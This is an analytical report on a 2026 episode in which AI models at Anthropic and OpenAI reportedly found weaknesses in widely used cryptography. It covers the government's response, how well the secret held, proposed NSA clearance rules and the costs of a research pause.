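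Outsiders immediately began to work out what was wrong. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators in its technical guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods it singled out that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. These curves are mathematical objects that secure much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers often use for weaknesses too small to exploit in practice. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA, the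 other main method in use.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that both companies would move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks.

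| Date | What became public | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | OpenAI had paused some work | AI research on code-breaking had become sensitive |
| 2 December | The official warning and technical guidance | AI had found real weaknesses in cryptography in use |
| 2 to 4 December | Outsiders' inferences and hints from people with sources | Elliptic curves were a likely place to look |
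| 5 December | The joint statement | Two companies had succeeded separately, and the flaws were mathematical |
| 6 December | Accounts of the summer talks and the pauses | Success might need a lot of compute, and the Americans had slowed down |

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering longer-lasting restrictions. AI company staff doing sensitive cryptography might need government clearances, and the NSA might see any important finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Geo News noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

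Neither proposal falls clearly within the four powers. The government could require clearances by contract, or use export controls to keep foreign staff off the work, but a company doing its own research with American employees would be largely outside both. So the plan probably depends on companies' consent or a new law. Consent may not be hard to get, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work, and when.

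### How well the secret held

No news reports revealed that anything had happened from the summer until the end of November, and a week later nobody had officially named the affected algorithms. The secret was kept fairly well, given that several competing companies and a government shared it. Soghoian understood that outside experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who spoke publicly risked being cut off from further information. The risk of missing the biggest event in their field could deter cryptographers more than a lawsuit would.

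But the conditions were unusually favourable for secrecy. The companies had no product to sell that depended on the findings, and they agreed with the government that releasing the details would be dangerous. By contrast, a company makes money from a new training method only by using it widely. Spies could also have stolen the details without the public finding out.

The two separate discoveries are evidence against a long monopoly. Both companies had built models good enough at mathematics, and both found flaws within months. Any developer that reaches the same level could try the same search. However, the companies haven't disclosed whether the weaknesses they found overlap, and AI researchers often move between the two companies, so the groups were less isolated from each other than GCHQ and the American academics had been.

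How soon a follower succeeds would depend on its models and its chips. Suppose that it is six months behind, and that the search took an American company one month of computing. With a tenth of the compute and no improvement in method, the follower would need

6 + 10 = 16 months

to get the same result. A stolen copy of the finding could save most of that. Unlike a training recipe, a mathematical shortcut may be worth most to a rival short of chips, provided the attack itself is cheap to run. This gives the government a better reason to guard such a finding closely than it has for most training methods.

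The official warning weakened the secret, because rivals learned from it that a search would succeed and roughly where to look. The NSA had little choice, because organisations won't replace their encryption without a reason. Post-quantum cryptography replaces both RSA and elliptic curves, so officials could tell people what to do without saying which method had failed. Few other warnings have that advantage. Soghoian objected that people who can't judge the danger from such a vague warning may panic and rush changes that take important systems down. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

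Whether the remaining secrecy is enough depends on how long people need it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for planning against quantum computers that works here too:

time the secret must last = time to replace the encryption + time the messages must stay private

The second term matters because, as the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to replace their own encryption within about seven months. If their messages must stay private for another five years, the weakness would have to remain unexploited for more than five and a half years. An organisation that takes three years to switch would need it to remain unexploited for eight. GCHQ's monopoly lasted six years at most. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, the first term matters most, so a few years of secrecy might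 be enough.

The research pause is harder to defend than the secrecy. It leaves less for spies to steal and gives defenders time to switch. But one of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working on the problem at the Americans' earlier pace, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The real loss may be smaller, because the American models kept improving during the pause and the companies could resume the work with stronger ones. The 90-day estimate is also for models in general, and official testers put the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

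The joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the forbidden work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The argument is persuasive about the long run but less so about the next year or two, when few foreign developers may have both the models and the compute, and when every month of delay gives people more time to replace old encryption.

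Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American communications and exploits weaknesses in other people's. It could decide that a newly found flaw was more useful left unrepaired. Soghoian raised the possibility that the NSA had already known about the latest weaknesses, though he had no evidence of this. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but he thought the procedure favoured secrecy and probably didn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.
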